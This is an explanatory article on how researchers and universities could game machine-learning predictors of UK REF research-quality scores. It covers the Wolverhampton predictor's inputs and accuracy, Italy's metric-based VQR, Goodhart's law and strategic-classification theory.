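# Gaming incentives in AI quality predictors that use journal, citation and authorship data for research assessment

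## Research assessment and the idea of predicting quality scores

A quality predictor is a computer model that estimates the score experts would give a research article. Its inputs are measured properties of the article, such as the journal it appeared in, how often other researchers have cited it and how many people wrote it. Some researchers have explored quality predictors as a cheaper way to run national research assessments, in which panels of academics read and grade universities' publications. However, researchers and universities can change many of these inputs without doing better research, and they gain from changing them if money or careers depend on the prediction.

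*Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) describes the first full-scale test of the idea for a national assessment. The team, based at the University of Wolverhampton, trained a predictor on provisional grades from the United Kingdom's 2021 assessment. They then advised the UK's funding bodies against adopting it, partly because they expected people to game it.

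### How the REF grades research

The UK distributes much of its public money for university research as block grants, which aren't tied to particular projects. To decide who gets this money, it can't judge proposals as a funder would for a single project. Instead, it uses a periodic exercise, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), to assess what each university has already produced.

REF 2021's *Guide to the REF results* (2022) lists three purposes for the exercise: to inform the division of research grants, to account for public investment, and to provide benchmarks of reputation. Reputation matters apart from funding. Thelwall and colleagues note that league tables based on the results influence students and researchers, and that universities use the results in publicity. They add that few countries combine expert review with performance-based funding.

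In the 2021 exercise, 157 institutions submitted work in 34 subject groups, called Units of Assessment, each with its own expert sub-panel. The sub-panels judged research outputs, the impact of research outside academia, and the environment in which staff worked. Outputs counted for 60% of the overall result. A department had to submit 2.5 outputs for each full-time-equivalent member of staff, with between one and five per person. Institutions submitted 185,594 outputs in total. Books, performances and software qualified, but about 82% of outputs were journal articles.

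Sub-panels grade outputs for originality, significance and rigour. Roughly, work is original if it adds something new, significant if it matters to other people, and rigorous if its methods support its conclusions. Each output receives a star score from 1* to 4*, or "unclassified" if it falls below 1*. Panel members do calibration exercises so that they apply similar standards. In 2021, they referred 6,340 outputs to other sub-panels for advice.

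The REF publishes only the share of a department's outputs at each star level. Individual scores stay with the panel and the REF team, so authors never officially learn what score an article received, or why. The funding bodies tell panel members to ignore journal impact factors, which measure the average number of citations to a journal's articles. In 2021, sub-panels in 11 of the 34 Units could consult citation data, and they seem to have given it a minor role, such as breaking ties. A predictor using journal and citation data would therefore give weight to evidence that the funding bodies had told panels to disregard or use sparingly.

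### What a score is worth

To calculate how their predictor would affect university budgets, Thelwall and colleagues gave 4* articles full funding value, 3* articles a quarter of that value, and lower-rated articles none.

| Score | Official meaning | Funding value |
|---|---|---|
| 4* | World-leading | 100% |
| 3* | Internationally excellent, but short of the highest standards | 25% |
| 2* | Recognised internationally | 0% |
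| 1* | Recognised nationally | 0% |
| Unclassified | Below the national standard, or outside the REF's definition of research | 0% |

The proportions match the formula that Research England, the body that distributes these grants in England, applies. UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* defines a department's quality score as:

quality score = 4 × (share of work at 4*) + 1 × (share of work at 3*)

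Research England multiplies this figure by the number of staff, then adjusts for subject costs and London locations. The scale used to reward 2* research as well. Wonkhe's *The history and future of QR funding for research* lists weights of 9, 3 and 1 for 4*, 3* and 2* research in 2010–11. The weight for 2* had fallen to zero by 2012–13, and the present four-to-one ratio between 4* and 3* dates from 2015–16.

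For example, a department with 40 full-time staff would therefore have 100 outputs. If 30 scored 4* and 50 scored 3*, its quality score for outputs would be 4 × 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.70. If one of the 3* articles had scored 4* instead, the score would be 4 × 0.31 + 0.49 = 1.73. The department's claim on the budget is this score multiplied by its 40 staff, so it would rise from 68 to 69.2, a gain of 1.2 before the adjustments for subject and location. A department of four people with ten outputs would also gain 1.2 from one such upgrade, a far bigger change relative to its size. Hiring another full-time researcher whose outputs all scored 3* would add only 1.0, and raising an article from 1* to 2* would add nothing.

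Research England also fixes the budget for each broad group of subjects in advance, so one university can gain funding only if others lose it. REF 2029 (2026), the team preparing the next exercise, says the results inform around £2 billion of public funding a year across the UK. The allocation that depends on volume and quality is about £1.3 billion in England, according to UKRI's *Quality-related research funding and the REF*. Outputs carry 60% of the weight, so roughly £780 million a year there depends on the grades of outputs and the number of staff behind them.

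### Predicting scores instead of reading

Expert reading on this scale takes a lot of labour. REF 2021 counted 900 academics and 220 users of research on its panels, and assessment lasted about a year. Thelwall and colleagues estimated the cost by assuming that 1,000 panel members each spent a quarter of a year on outputs, or 250 person-years in all. Each percentage point of journal articles scored by a model would then save about two person-years, or £160,000 at £80,000 per person-year.

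They call this a "wild estimate", and it may be too high, since one comment in their focus groups with panel members was that some might need only ten minutes per output. Even on the team's own figures, a model that scored every journal article would save around £16 million per exercise, while the results influence how about £2 billion is distributed every year. Panel members would welcome the extra time, because many spend most of a summer on the work. But a predictor could cost more than it saved even if it distorted research only a little.

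In *Can artificial intelligence assess the quality of academic journal articles*, a blog post about the project, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) contrast two ways for a computer to produce quality scores. A knowledge-based system applies facts about its task that people have supplied, while machine learning finds patterns in examples. The team used machine learning because there is no body of knowledge about research quality that would work across disciplines.

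The team used supervised learning, in which the examples come with the right answers. The funding bodies gave the team provisional scores for 148,977 journal articles. For a given Unit of Assessment, the team took some of the articles, recorded their inputs, and ran an algorithm that searched for a rule connecting the inputs to the scores. They then applied the rule to the articles they had held back and counted how often the predicted score matched the panel's. Testing on held-back articles is essential because a sufficiently flexible rule can fit every quirk of the articles it came from and still be useless for new ones.

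Suppose that in one subject, 80 out of 100 training articles by large teams in highly cited journals had scored 4*. The algorithm would tend to predict 4* for another such article, with a probability of about 80%. The real predictor combined roughly a thousand inputs. In its basic form, it matched the panel's score for 72% of articles in its most predictable subject, and for far fewer in most others.

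This procedure cannot distinguish an input that makes research better from one that merely accompanies good research. Large teams may do better work because they pool more skills, or promising projects may attract more people, but the algorithm would learn the same rule in either case. A panel member has the full text and decades of experience in the field, whereas the predictor had only titles, abstracts, keywords and bibliometrics (statistics about publications, such as citation counts). Thelwall and colleagues concluded that these inputs allowed only a guess at originality and no assessment of rigour.

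### Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

When funding depends on a prediction, the people it affects have a reason to care about the inputs. Their efforts to change them can be harmless or even useful. *Improvement* means changing an input by making the research better. For example, a department might bring in an overseas specialist to help design an experiment, which makes the experiment sounder and adds an author to the paper. *Gaming* means changing an input to raise the predicted score without improving the research, such as by inviting the specialist to become an author after the paper is finished. Both add one author, so a predictor that uses the author count cannot distinguish between them.

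The second invitation is an example of *gift authorship*, which means listing someone as an author who did not contribute enough to deserve it. A more familiar example is a junior researcher adding the head of the laboratory to a paper that the head has only skimmed. A *citation cartel* is a group of authors or journals that cite one another to raise their citation counts. For example, the editors of two journals might agree to fill their review articles with references to each other's recent issues.

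The worry reflects Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, formulated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Policymakers had noticed stable statistical relationships involving the money supply and hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart observed that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, about the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

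For a quality predictor, Goodhart's law applies to the link between inputs and scores. The Wolverhampton team found that link in articles whose authors were not trying to influence a predictor. If authors start to write, sign and cite with the predictor in mind, the link may weaken, and a model that was accurate on old articles will then overrate new ones. The old articles were already subject to similar pressures, since universities have long rewarded citations and prestigious journals when they hire and promote. Goodhart's law also describes only a tendency, so a funding body would still need to know how quickly a given input will lose its value, and how far.

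### The 2022 warning

The funding bodies published the Wolverhampton report in December 2022. In its recommendations, Thelwall and colleagues wrote that AI predictions would push researchers towards conservative choices, such as aiming for high-impact journals, and would "encourage gaming, such as gift authorship or citation cartels". They recommended that the REF use the system for pilot testing only.

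The team listed the pursuit of high-impact journals separately from gaming. This makes some sense, because aiming for a demanding journal may lead a researcher to write a better paper, while adding an author who contributed nothing does not improve a paper. Choosing a topic or venue only to raise the predicted score would still count as gaming in the sense defined above.

They rated the incentives for gaming as moderate if the model replaced human scores for a large block of articles, and mild if panels still scored nearly everything. They also thought that using many inputs would discourage gaming, because a learned rule does not guarantee that a higher value on any one input will raise the prediction. In some fields, having many authors might even lower an article's predicted score. Focus group participants countered that people may respond to very weak signals, and that university managers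 might promote whatever the model appeared to favour. Limiting the predictor's role should keep gaming minor if universities respond to an input's real effect on their score, but it will help much less if they respond to what they believe the system rewards.

In their 2023 blog post, Thelwall and colleagues considered showing the predictions to panel members as advice, but judged that the incentive to overvalue journal impact factors slightly outweighed the benefits. They did not mention gift authorship or cartels in the post. They thought the risk might be justified if the models became more accurate or if the perverse incentives did not appear in a pilot.

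The warning is a forecast, because human panels decided the scores in REF2021 and the predictor has never been used to award them. Researchers have therefore had no reason yet to change their author lists because of it. The team tested how well their model reproduced past scores, but relied on argument and the views of panel members to judge how it would affect behaviour. Evidence of that effect has to come mainly from places where institutions already reward citations, journals or authorship.

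The REF is unlikely to supply a direct test soon. *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the final guidance for the 2029 exercise forbids panel members to use AI to generate quality judgements. *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports Catriona Firth of Research England as saying that even the following exercise would adopt nothing "completely radical and different" without testing it first.

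## How the predictor turns journal, citation and author data into a score

How easily people could game the Wolverhampton predictor depends on its inputs and how it combines them. *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023), a journal article drawn from the 2022 report, describes both.

### The articles and their scores

The 148,977 provisional scores dated from early March 2022. The funding bodies left out the University of Wolverhampton's own articles for security reasons, and the team had to delete the scores by 10 May 2022. No one else can repeat the experiment or retrain the model on different inputs.

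The team searched for each article in Scopus, a commercial database of publications and citations, and found 134,215. They then removed 184 articles with a score of zero. Some of these zeros seem to reflect an author's contribution rather than the quality of the research. In a few cases, the same article received 4* for one author and zero for a co-author, which suggests that the panel did not believe the co-author had contributed substantially. A model trained without such cases cannot learn to judge contributions this way, so people would still have to do it.

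After removing duplicates within each Unit of Assessment, the team had 122,331 articles. It set aside those from 2019 and 2020, which had little time to collect citations, and those with abstracts shorter than 500 characters, which were often letters or guidelines. The main set was the remaining 84,966 articles from 2014–18, so the accuracy figures come from the articles that suited the method best.

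The model assigned each article one of three levels: 4*, 3*, or 2* and below. Only 2,041 of the original articles had scored 1*, which is very few for an algorithm to learn from. Merging them with the 2* articles makes no difference to funding.

### Three sets of inputs

The team compared three sets of inputs, each of which contained the one before. The smallest had nine inputs:

| Input | Why the team expected it to help |
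|---|---|
| Normalised citation score of the article | In many subjects, more cited articles had scored higher in the 2014 REF |
| Number of authors | Articles with more authors tend to attract more citations |
| Number of institutions | Articles from more institutions tend to attract more citations |
| Number of countries | Articles from more countries tend to attract more citations |
| Number of journal articles by the first author in 2014–20 | Productive authors tend to attract more citations |
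| First author's average normalised citation score | Authors of highly cited work may write better articles |
| Highest average normalised citation score of any author | An important author may appear anywhere in the list |
| Number of pages | Longer articles may contain more, though some prestigious journals want short ones |
| Readability of the abstract | Readability has a weak association with citations |

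Most of these reasons concern citations. The team began with inputs that had helped earlier researchers predict citation counts, and assumed that whatever attracts citations would often go with a high quality score too. Adding one name to an article can change four of the nine inputs: the numbers of authors, institutions and countries, and the highest citation average among the authors.

The relationship between an input and the score can differ by subject. In Clinical Medicine, five-page articles were the most likely to receive 4*, apparently because some prestigious journals impose short page limits. In Public Health, longer articles tended to score higher. The team trained a separate model for each Unit, so each model could learn the pattern in its own subject.

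The normalised citation score allows comparisons between subjects and years with different citation habits:

normalised citation score = ln(1 + c) / m

Here c is the number of citations the article has received, and ln is the natural logarithm. The denominator m is the average of ln(1 + citations) for all Scopus articles in the same narrow field and year. If Scopus lists an article under several fields, m is the average of those fields' averages. A score of 1 means the article has average citation impact for its field and year. The logarithm reduces the effect of the few articles with enormous numbers of citations, any one of which could otherwise raise a whole field's average.

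The logarithm also makes each extra citation add less to an article's citation score than the one before. If m is 2, five more citations would raise an uncited article's score from 0 to 0.90, but would raise the score of an article with 20 citations only from 1.52 to 1.63. Traded citations would therefore raise this input most for articles that hardly anyone else cites. They would also slightly raise the averages for those articles' authors and journals.

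The second set of inputs adds the journal citation rate, the average normalised citation score of a journal's articles. The team kept this rate separate because UKRI had signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which opposes using journal metrics as a substitute for judging individual articles. Thelwall and colleagues argued that the declaration allows a journal measure as one input among many, but they still wanted universities and funders to see how well a model could do without one.

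The third set reaches 1,000 inputs by adding 990 journal names, words and short phrases from titles, abstracts and keywords. The team had hundreds of thousands of candidates, so it used a chi-squared test to pick the ones whose frequency differed most between score levels. For example, a phrase that appeared in 30% of 4* articles but 5% of 2* articles would do well on this test.

The team also tried using word counts and the numbers of figures and tables from the articles' full texts. They could match only 36,790 of the articles to copies in open repositories, and many copies contained stray line numbers or copyright notices. Accuracy fell slightly, probably because the model had fewer training examples.

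### From inputs to a prediction

Variants of random forests and gradient boosting did best of the 32 algorithms the team tested. Both use decision trees, which sort articles by comparing their inputs with thresholds. For example, a tree might first separate articles with a normalised citation score above 1.8, then label those in journals with a citation rate above 1.3 as 4*. Further branches would sort the rest.

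A single tree is crude, so the algorithms combine at least 100. A random forest grows each tree from a different random sample of the training articles and pools their predictions. Gradient boosting grows the trees one after another, each correcting some of the remaining errors. The algorithms then predict a level for each article and estimate the probability that this level is correct.

Because trees use thresholds, a small change to an input may not change the prediction. An extra author might raise a borderline article from 3* to 4* but have no effect on the prediction for a similar article. This makes the benefit of gaming hard to predict for any one article, though a university that submits hundreds could still gain on average.

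The team trained the models on 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles in each Unit and tested them on the others. Machine learning researchers often train on 90% of their data, but a REF panel would then have to read 90% of the articles itself. More training data gave somewhat better predictions. The team repeated every test ten times with different random splits and reported the average.

Thelwall and colleagues also reported only the most accurate algorithm for each Unit. Six variants performed about equally well, so the top one may sometimes have come first by chance. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their results slightly optimistic.

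### Accuracy by subject

Trained on half of the articles with all 1,000 inputs, the models for Chemistry and for Economics and Econometrics matched the panel's score 72% of the time. Agreement exceeded 60% in twelve Units and was lowest in Education, at 46%.

Raw accuracy can mislead, because a model could do fairly well in some subjects by giving every article the most common score. The team therefore calculated how much of the remaining gap a model had closed:

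accuracy above the baseline = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the share of articles with the most common score, which is the accuracy of guessing that score every time. In Chemistry, the model was right for 72% of articles and reached 42% above the baseline, which implies a baseline of about 52%. The 42% is the share of guessing's errors that the model recovered, or about 20 of the 48 articles in every 100 that guessing would miss.

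Seven Units scored at least 30% above the baseline: Clinical Medicine, Public Health, Biological Sciences, Earth Systems, Chemistry, Physics, and Economics. Most of the social sciences did much worse, and many humanities Units were close to the baseline.

Correlations between the predicted and actual scores follow a similar pattern. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The team calculated institution-level correlations only for the more predictable Units.

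| Unit of Assessment | Articles, 2014–18 | Correlation for individual articles | Correlation for institutions' averages | Correlation for institutions' totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 7,274 | 0.562 | 0.895 | 0.998 |
| Economics and Econometrics | 1,083 | 0.511 | 0.862 | 0.974 |
| Chemistry | 2,314 | 0.505 | 0.897 | 0.978 |
| Physics | 3,617 | 0.472 | 0.855 | 0.989 |
| Mathematical Sciences | 3,159 | 0.328 | 0.664 | 0.984 |
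| Engineering | 12,511 | 0.271 | – | – |
| Law | 1,166 | 0.101 | – | – |
| Philosophy | 426 | 0.070 | – | – |
| Art and Design | 665 | 0.028 | – | – |

For Philosophy and for Art and Design, the 95% confidence intervals include zero, so those models may have learned nothing useful. Small numbers of articles are part of the reason, but Engineering had the most articles of any Unit and its result was still only 0.271, so the subject itself must matter too.

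Thelwall and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that citations give some indication of influence in the natural sciences, where articles tend to build on earlier ones, but less in the humanities, where a citation may simply identify a source or an opponent and the most influential works are often books. The second is that some fields contain rival schools that disagree about what good research is, so the model has no stable standard to learn.

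Judging the 72% fairly requires knowing how consistently the panels score. The REF does not measure this, but co-authors at different universities can submit the same article, and about a quarter of the outputs were such duplicates. Within a Unit, copies of an article received the same score 98.9% of the time. That figure is probably too high to use as a measure of consistency, because many panels seem to have looked for copies and made their scores match.

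The team instead relied on Archaeology, where the panel did not seem to have checked systematically and the scores agreed 86.4% of the time. They call this a weak estimate. Archaeology had only 44 duplicated articles, so chance alone could move the figure by ten percentage points, and other subjects may be more or less consistent. If the estimate is roughly right, the best models fall about 14 points short of human agreement, and most models much further. When copies went to different Units, their scores agreed only 59% of the time, although those panels may legitimately have applied different standards.

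### Why totals look better than individual predictions

Funding depends on a department's overall results, which appear much easier to predict than individual articles' scores. In Clinical Medicine, the correlation rises from 0.562 for individual articles to 0.998 for institutions' total scores.

This is partly because overestimates and underestimates of individual articles cancel out in a university's average. But much of the rise in correlation from averages to totals comes from universities submitting different numbers of articles. Suppose three universities submit 10, 100 and 400 articles, with true average scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55 on the funding scale. Their true totals are 5, 60 and 220. Giving every article 0.55 without reading any of them would produce totals of 5.5, 55 and 220, which correlate with the true totals at more than 0.999. A correlation of 0.998 is therefore poor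 evidence that a model can tell good research from bad.

The model's errors also did not cancel completely. Because a mistake can only lower the score of a 4* article and only raise that of a 2* article, strong departments tended to lose and weak ones to gain. When the team replaced half of the scores in the main set with predictions, some small submissions gained or lost up to 25% on the predicted articles, or up to 8% once the work that people had scored was included. For submissions with more than 250 predicted articles, the equivalent figures were 6% and 2%. The team considered these shifts much too large to accept.

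Gaming would make errors cancel even less reliably. Random errors cancel because some predictions are too high and others too low. If a university added well-cited co-authors to all its papers to raise their predicted scores, any resulting inflation would remain even after hundreds of predictions were added together.

### What the model seems to have learned

The team did not measure how much each input contributed to the machine learning predictions. Their early statistical tests had indicated that journal citation rates were important, and they also examined which words accompanied high and low scores.

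Across all subjects, the strongest associations between wording and scores were mostly matters of style. The word "we" appeared in over 72% of 4* articles but under 44% of those at 1* or 2*. "Here we show" was also more common in high-scoring articles, while "this article" and "study" were more common in low-scoring ones. Thelwall and colleagues think these phrases reflect journals' house styles. In medicine, for instance, mentions of funding were associated with high scores, at least partly because the *Lancet* journals include funding details in their abstracts.

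Other phrases are more closely related to the research. "Randomly assigned" suggests a randomised trial, a strong design for testing a treatment. In several subjects, words such as "interviews" and topics connected with university teaching were associated with low scores. Such studies may have been weaker on average, or the panels may have valued them less. Either way, a model that learned the association could mark down an excellent interview study because of its method.

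The team planned to build a more "responsible" version that used text and citations but ignored journal names and journal citation rates. They abandoned the idea when they saw that abstracts revealed information about the journal, which meant a model could still reward the journal without being given it as an input.

The journal is a limited guide to quality. Two articles picked at random from the same journal had a 48.7% chance of having the same REF score. Economics was the most consistent subject, at 67%.

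The team also looked at 500 articles that an earlier version of the model had scored wrongly with high confidence. They lacked the expertise to be sure why, but found some plausible explanations. Large medical studies in prestigious journals had sometimes received only 3*, perhaps because their results were negative or routine. Publishing guidelines written by big committees could attract many citations without containing much research. Work on medical ethics might be respected but rarely cited. In all these cases, citations are a poor guide to quality even without any gaming.

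### Inputs the team rejected as too easy to manipulate

The designers left altmetrics out of the predictor's inputs. Altmetrics count attention outside the scholarly literature, such as mentions on social media. They had mostly low correlations with scores in the 2014 REF, and Thelwall and colleagues judged that the "ease of gaming" altmetrics would make it irresponsible to use them.

They excluded a more useful input, reader counts from Mendeley, a program that researchers use to store and share references. These counts correlated substantially with the 2014 scores, but a university could inflate the counts without breaking any rules by encouraging its staff to join Mendeley and save one another's articles.

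This standard seems hard to reconcile with some of the inputs the team kept, which are harder to influence than those it removed but still open to manipulation. Adding a colleague to an author list may take little more effort than persuading colleagues to save an article in Mendeley, although gift authorship is riskier because a panel can question whether the person contributed enough. Citations are harder to produce than Mendeley readers because someone has to publish the article that contains them, but authors can cite themselves.

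### Italy's fixed rule

Italy has used citations and journal metrics to award scores in a national research assessment, the Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca (VQR), or evaluation of research quality. A government agency called ANVUR runs the VQR, and the government uses the results to allocate part of its university funding. Two rounds covered research from 2004–10 and 2011–14. In the later round, 52,677 researchers submitted 118,036 outputs.

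Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2018), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, describe how ANVUR scored articles in the sciences, engineering and medicine. An algorithm combined the number of citations with a journal indicator, such as the impact factor. If the two were consistent, the algorithm assigned the article to a class. If they conflicted, as when a highly cited article had appeared in a journal with a low impact factor, the article went to peer reviewers. The classes had fixed values:

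| Round | Values of the classes, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2004–10 | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 |
| 2011–14 | 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0 |

The journal indicator could vary between articles. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) lists four main options for the 2011–14 round, two from each of two databases. ANVUR converted citations and journal indicators into percentiles within each field to make them comparable. In Economics and Statistics, articles received scores based on a journal ranking that the panel drew up. Most other social sciences and the humanities relied on peer review.

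The Italian rule is like a small decision tree designed by hand, and Thelwall and colleagues note that their algorithms could have imitated it. But it presents a different target for gaming than the REF predictor does. Italian researchers knew which two measures mattered, although raising only one might send an article to reviewers. The REF predictor's rule would differ between subjects and would not exist until panels had scored the training articles.

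ANVUR added together scores from an algorithm and scores from reviewers, so it needed the two methods to give similar results. If the algorithm were more generous than the reviewers, a university would gain from having more of its articles scored by the algorithm. In each round, ANVUR therefore had a random sample of about 10% of the articles scored by both methods. After the first experiment, with 9,199 articles, it reported "a more than adequate concordance" between the two methods.

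Critics disputed this. Baccini and De Nicolao, in *Do they agree?* (2015), found good agreement only in Economics and Statistics. When ANVUR later released the data for individual articles, Baccini and colleagues recalculated the results using Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa has the same form as accuracy above the baseline, except that it compares the result with the agreement expected by chance. The weighted version used here gives partial credit for near misses. In the first experiment, kappa was 0.34 overall. It ranged from 0.17 in Industrial and Information Engineering to 0.35 in Biology, except in Economics and Statistics, where it was 0.54. But the economics reviewers, unlike those in other fields, knew they were taking part in an experiment. In the second experiment, when all fields followed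 the same procedure, economics no longer stood out.

ANVUR had also left out 1,602 articles for which the algorithm produced no score. Counting these as cases without agreement lowers the overall kappa to 0.23. That seems harsh, since ANVUR never intended the algorithm to score such articles. But kappa is low even without them, at 0.34, and Baccini and colleagues conclude that metrics should not replace peer review for individual articles.

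Human reviewers may not agree with one another much better. Traag and colleagues used 4,560 articles from the second experiment that two reviewers had each scored from 3 to 30. They treated one reviewer's score as the target and compared how closely the other reviewer's score, the citations and the journal metrics matched it. For individual articles, all three typically differed from the target by about three points.

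At the university level, the discrepancies were generally smaller, and in most fields the metrics did about as well as the second reviewer. Physics was an exception, with a typical discrepancy of 1.9 points for citations and 1 point between reviewers. The three authors, two of whom worked for ANVUR, acknowledge that their comparison uses a single reviewer as the standard. Real assessments usually combine several opinions, which should be more reliable.

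These findings are compatible, because a formula's scores can agree poorly with a reviewer's and still agree no worse than another reviewer's would. That strengthens the case for using metrics to assess whole universities, but it does less to justify ANVUR's mixture of methods, because two methods can agree equally well with a reviewer and still favour different universities. Traag and colleagues also warn that researchers may change their behaviour to improve their indicators, and they cite work suggesting that Italian authors had done so by citing one another.

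## Why a useful correlation becomes an incentive to game

An input can predict quality without affecting it. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university whose records show that the make of car an applicant's parents drive to the visit day predicts success in the degree. The car doesn't affect marks, but families with expensive cars tend to have other advantages that do. If the university favoured applicants with expensive cars, families without those advantages would rent one for the day, and the car would soon predict very little.

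Author counts could also stop predicting quality if researchers gamed them. Suppose that strong articles in some field average six authors and weak ones three, because ambitious projects need more people. A predictor that favoured long author lists would do well on these articles. If researchers then added three names to each weak article, both groups would average six authors and the count would no longer separate strong work from weak.

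The correlation would hold if everyone added the same number of names, since strong articles would then have nine authors and weak ones six. Much of the damage therefore comes from some people gaming more than others. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured such differences by paying 1,557 people in Kenya to change how they used their phones. They estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than someone at the 10th. Researchers probably differ too, since a well-connected professor can find willing co-authors more easily than a newcomer.

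### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In the standard version, an assessor publishes a rule for scoring people, and each person then changes their inputs if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The assessor wants a rule that will still be accurate after everyone responds to it. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, traces this version to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues.

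Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, write each person's best response as:

a* = the action a in A that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x)

Here x is the list of the person's current inputs, a is a change to them, and A is the set of changes the person could make. The assessor's rule is f, so f(x + a) is the score after the change. The cost of making change a from x is c(a; x), in the same units as the score. The best response, a*, is the change that maximizes the score minus the cost. Making no change has zero cost, so people leave their inputs alone if every available change costs more than it adds to the score.

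Many decisions depend on passing a threshold, so extra points that don't move a score across it are worth nothing. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that people take the easiest action that gets them across, whether or not it makes them better qualified, as long as the prize is worth more to them than the effort. REF grades have such thresholds, because an article that almost reaches 4* earns the same as any other 3* article.

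### A causal test for gaming and improvement

The best-response formula predicts what people will do, but not whether their work will get better. Miller and colleagues add a causal model to address that question. They imagine a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. The company's records could show the same correlation in either case. But if contributing doesn't build skill, applicants who rush out contributions will raise their scores without becoming better programmers.

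They define the improvement that a rule f produces as:

I(f) = average true quality after people respond to f − average true quality before

A rule f counts as encouraging improvement if I(f) is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can pass even if some people game it. For a single article, the equivalent test is whether changing an input would make the research better.

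Applying the test to the author list separates the effect of a name from the effect of the work. If a specialist helps to design a study, any improvement comes from the design, and the extra name only records that the specialist took part.

Good work may attract citations, but they arrive after publication, so they cannot improve the article that a panel reads. Miller and colleagues define gaming only by its effect on quality, though they note that people often use the word as a moral judgement. Under their definition, even publicising a good article counts as gaming if it raises the predicted score, although the publicity may help other researchers.

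Choosing a demanding journal can improve a paper, game the quality predictor, or do both. The referees may demand another analysis, but the journal's name can raise the predicted score without changing the text.

It might seem that an assessor could prevent gaming by using only inputs that affect quality. Miller and colleagues show that this is too simple, because a rule based on an input with no effect on quality can still encourage improvement. In their example, the rule rewards only z, which has no effect on quality, while a second input, x, does affect it. For research, z might be citations and x the care taken over a study. Changing the inputs by a_x and a_z costs:

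cost = ½ (C₁₁a_x² + 2C₁₂a_x a_z + C₂₂a_z²)

The constants C₁₁ and C₂₂ determine how hard it is to change each input alone, and C₁₂ determines how changing one affects the difficulty of changing the other. With the constants scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, the best response changes x by −C₁₂, and average quality changes by the same amount. If C₁₂ is negative, raising both inputs together takes less effort than raising them separately, so rewarding citations also produces more careful studies. If C₁₂ is zero, people raise only citations. If it is positive, they take less care than before.

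Whether rewarding citations improves research depends partly on the easiest way to get them. Writing something useful may be the easiest way for an isolated researcher, but it may not be for one whose friends will trade citations.

### Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as causal discovery, the task of working out which variables affect others. They show how to turn any method that always solves the design problem into one that solves the causal problem.

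Suppose an analyst knows that author counts and quality are directly linked, but not which affects the other. The analyst asks a perfect rule designer for a rule that raises quality when people can freely change the author count but nothing else. If such a rule exists, author counts must affect quality; otherwise, quality must affect author counts. The analyst could repeat this for each linked pair to find the direction of every link. The proof assumes that no hidden factor drives both variables in a pair, and that whenever one variable affects another, some change to the first will raise the second.

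Records of past behaviour, such as the REF scores, cannot generally settle the direction of these links. The scores show which articles did well, but not how the same study would have scored with another author. A larger set of past scores would make the predictor more accurate without solving this problem. Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible under their theorem, but an assessor is unlikely to create them without some causal reasoning.

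An assessor can also learn about causes by experiment. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) describes an assessor who tries several rules and observes both how people respond and how their true outcomes change. Bechavod and colleagues show that an assessor can sometimes learn about causes through ordinary retraining. If a rule rewards an input that has no effect on quality, people change that input, its correlation with quality weakens, and the next version of the model gives it less weight.

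Retraining would be slow for the REF because panels would have to read articles that researchers had produced in response to each rule, and the exercises are seven or eight years apart. Retraining can also fail. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, the cycle of gaming and retraining sometimes settled slowly or not at all.

Gift authorship creates a further problem because it violates Bechavod and colleagues' assumption that people really change the input, as a student does by studying for an exam. Cheating would raise the mark without showing whether studying helps. Similarly, if many added authors contributed nothing, a retrained model might learn to ignore team size even in a field where real collaboration improved the work.

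### What a university stands to gain

For a single article, the incentive to change an input is roughly:

expected gain = p × d × V − c

Here p is the chance that the model, rather than a panel, scores the article, which depends on how the funding body uses the model. d is how much the change alters the article's chance of a higher grade, V is the value of moving up to that grade, and c is the cost of making the change. The formula assumes that the change doesn't affect a panel's score, as with an extra name that the panel ignores.

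The figures in this example are invented, except for the four-to-one ratio between funding for 4* and 3* articles, which comes from the English funding formula. Suppose a 4* article brings a university £40,000 over the years in which it counts, and a 3* article brings £10,000. The model scores half of all articles, and adding a well-cited author who doesn't deserve authorship raises an article's chance of getting the next grade by four percentage points. The author's time and the risk of exposure cost the equivalent of £300.

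| Step | Value of the step | Expected benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3* to 4* | £30,000 | £600 | £300 |
| 2* to 3* | £10,000 | £200 | −£100 |
| 1* to 2* | £0 | £0 | −£300 |

The same gift pays only when it moves an article from 3* to 4*, a step worth three times as much as the one from 2* to 3*. Many articles could make that move, because about half of the provisional scores in the Wolverhampton study were 3*, compared with about 15% at 2*.

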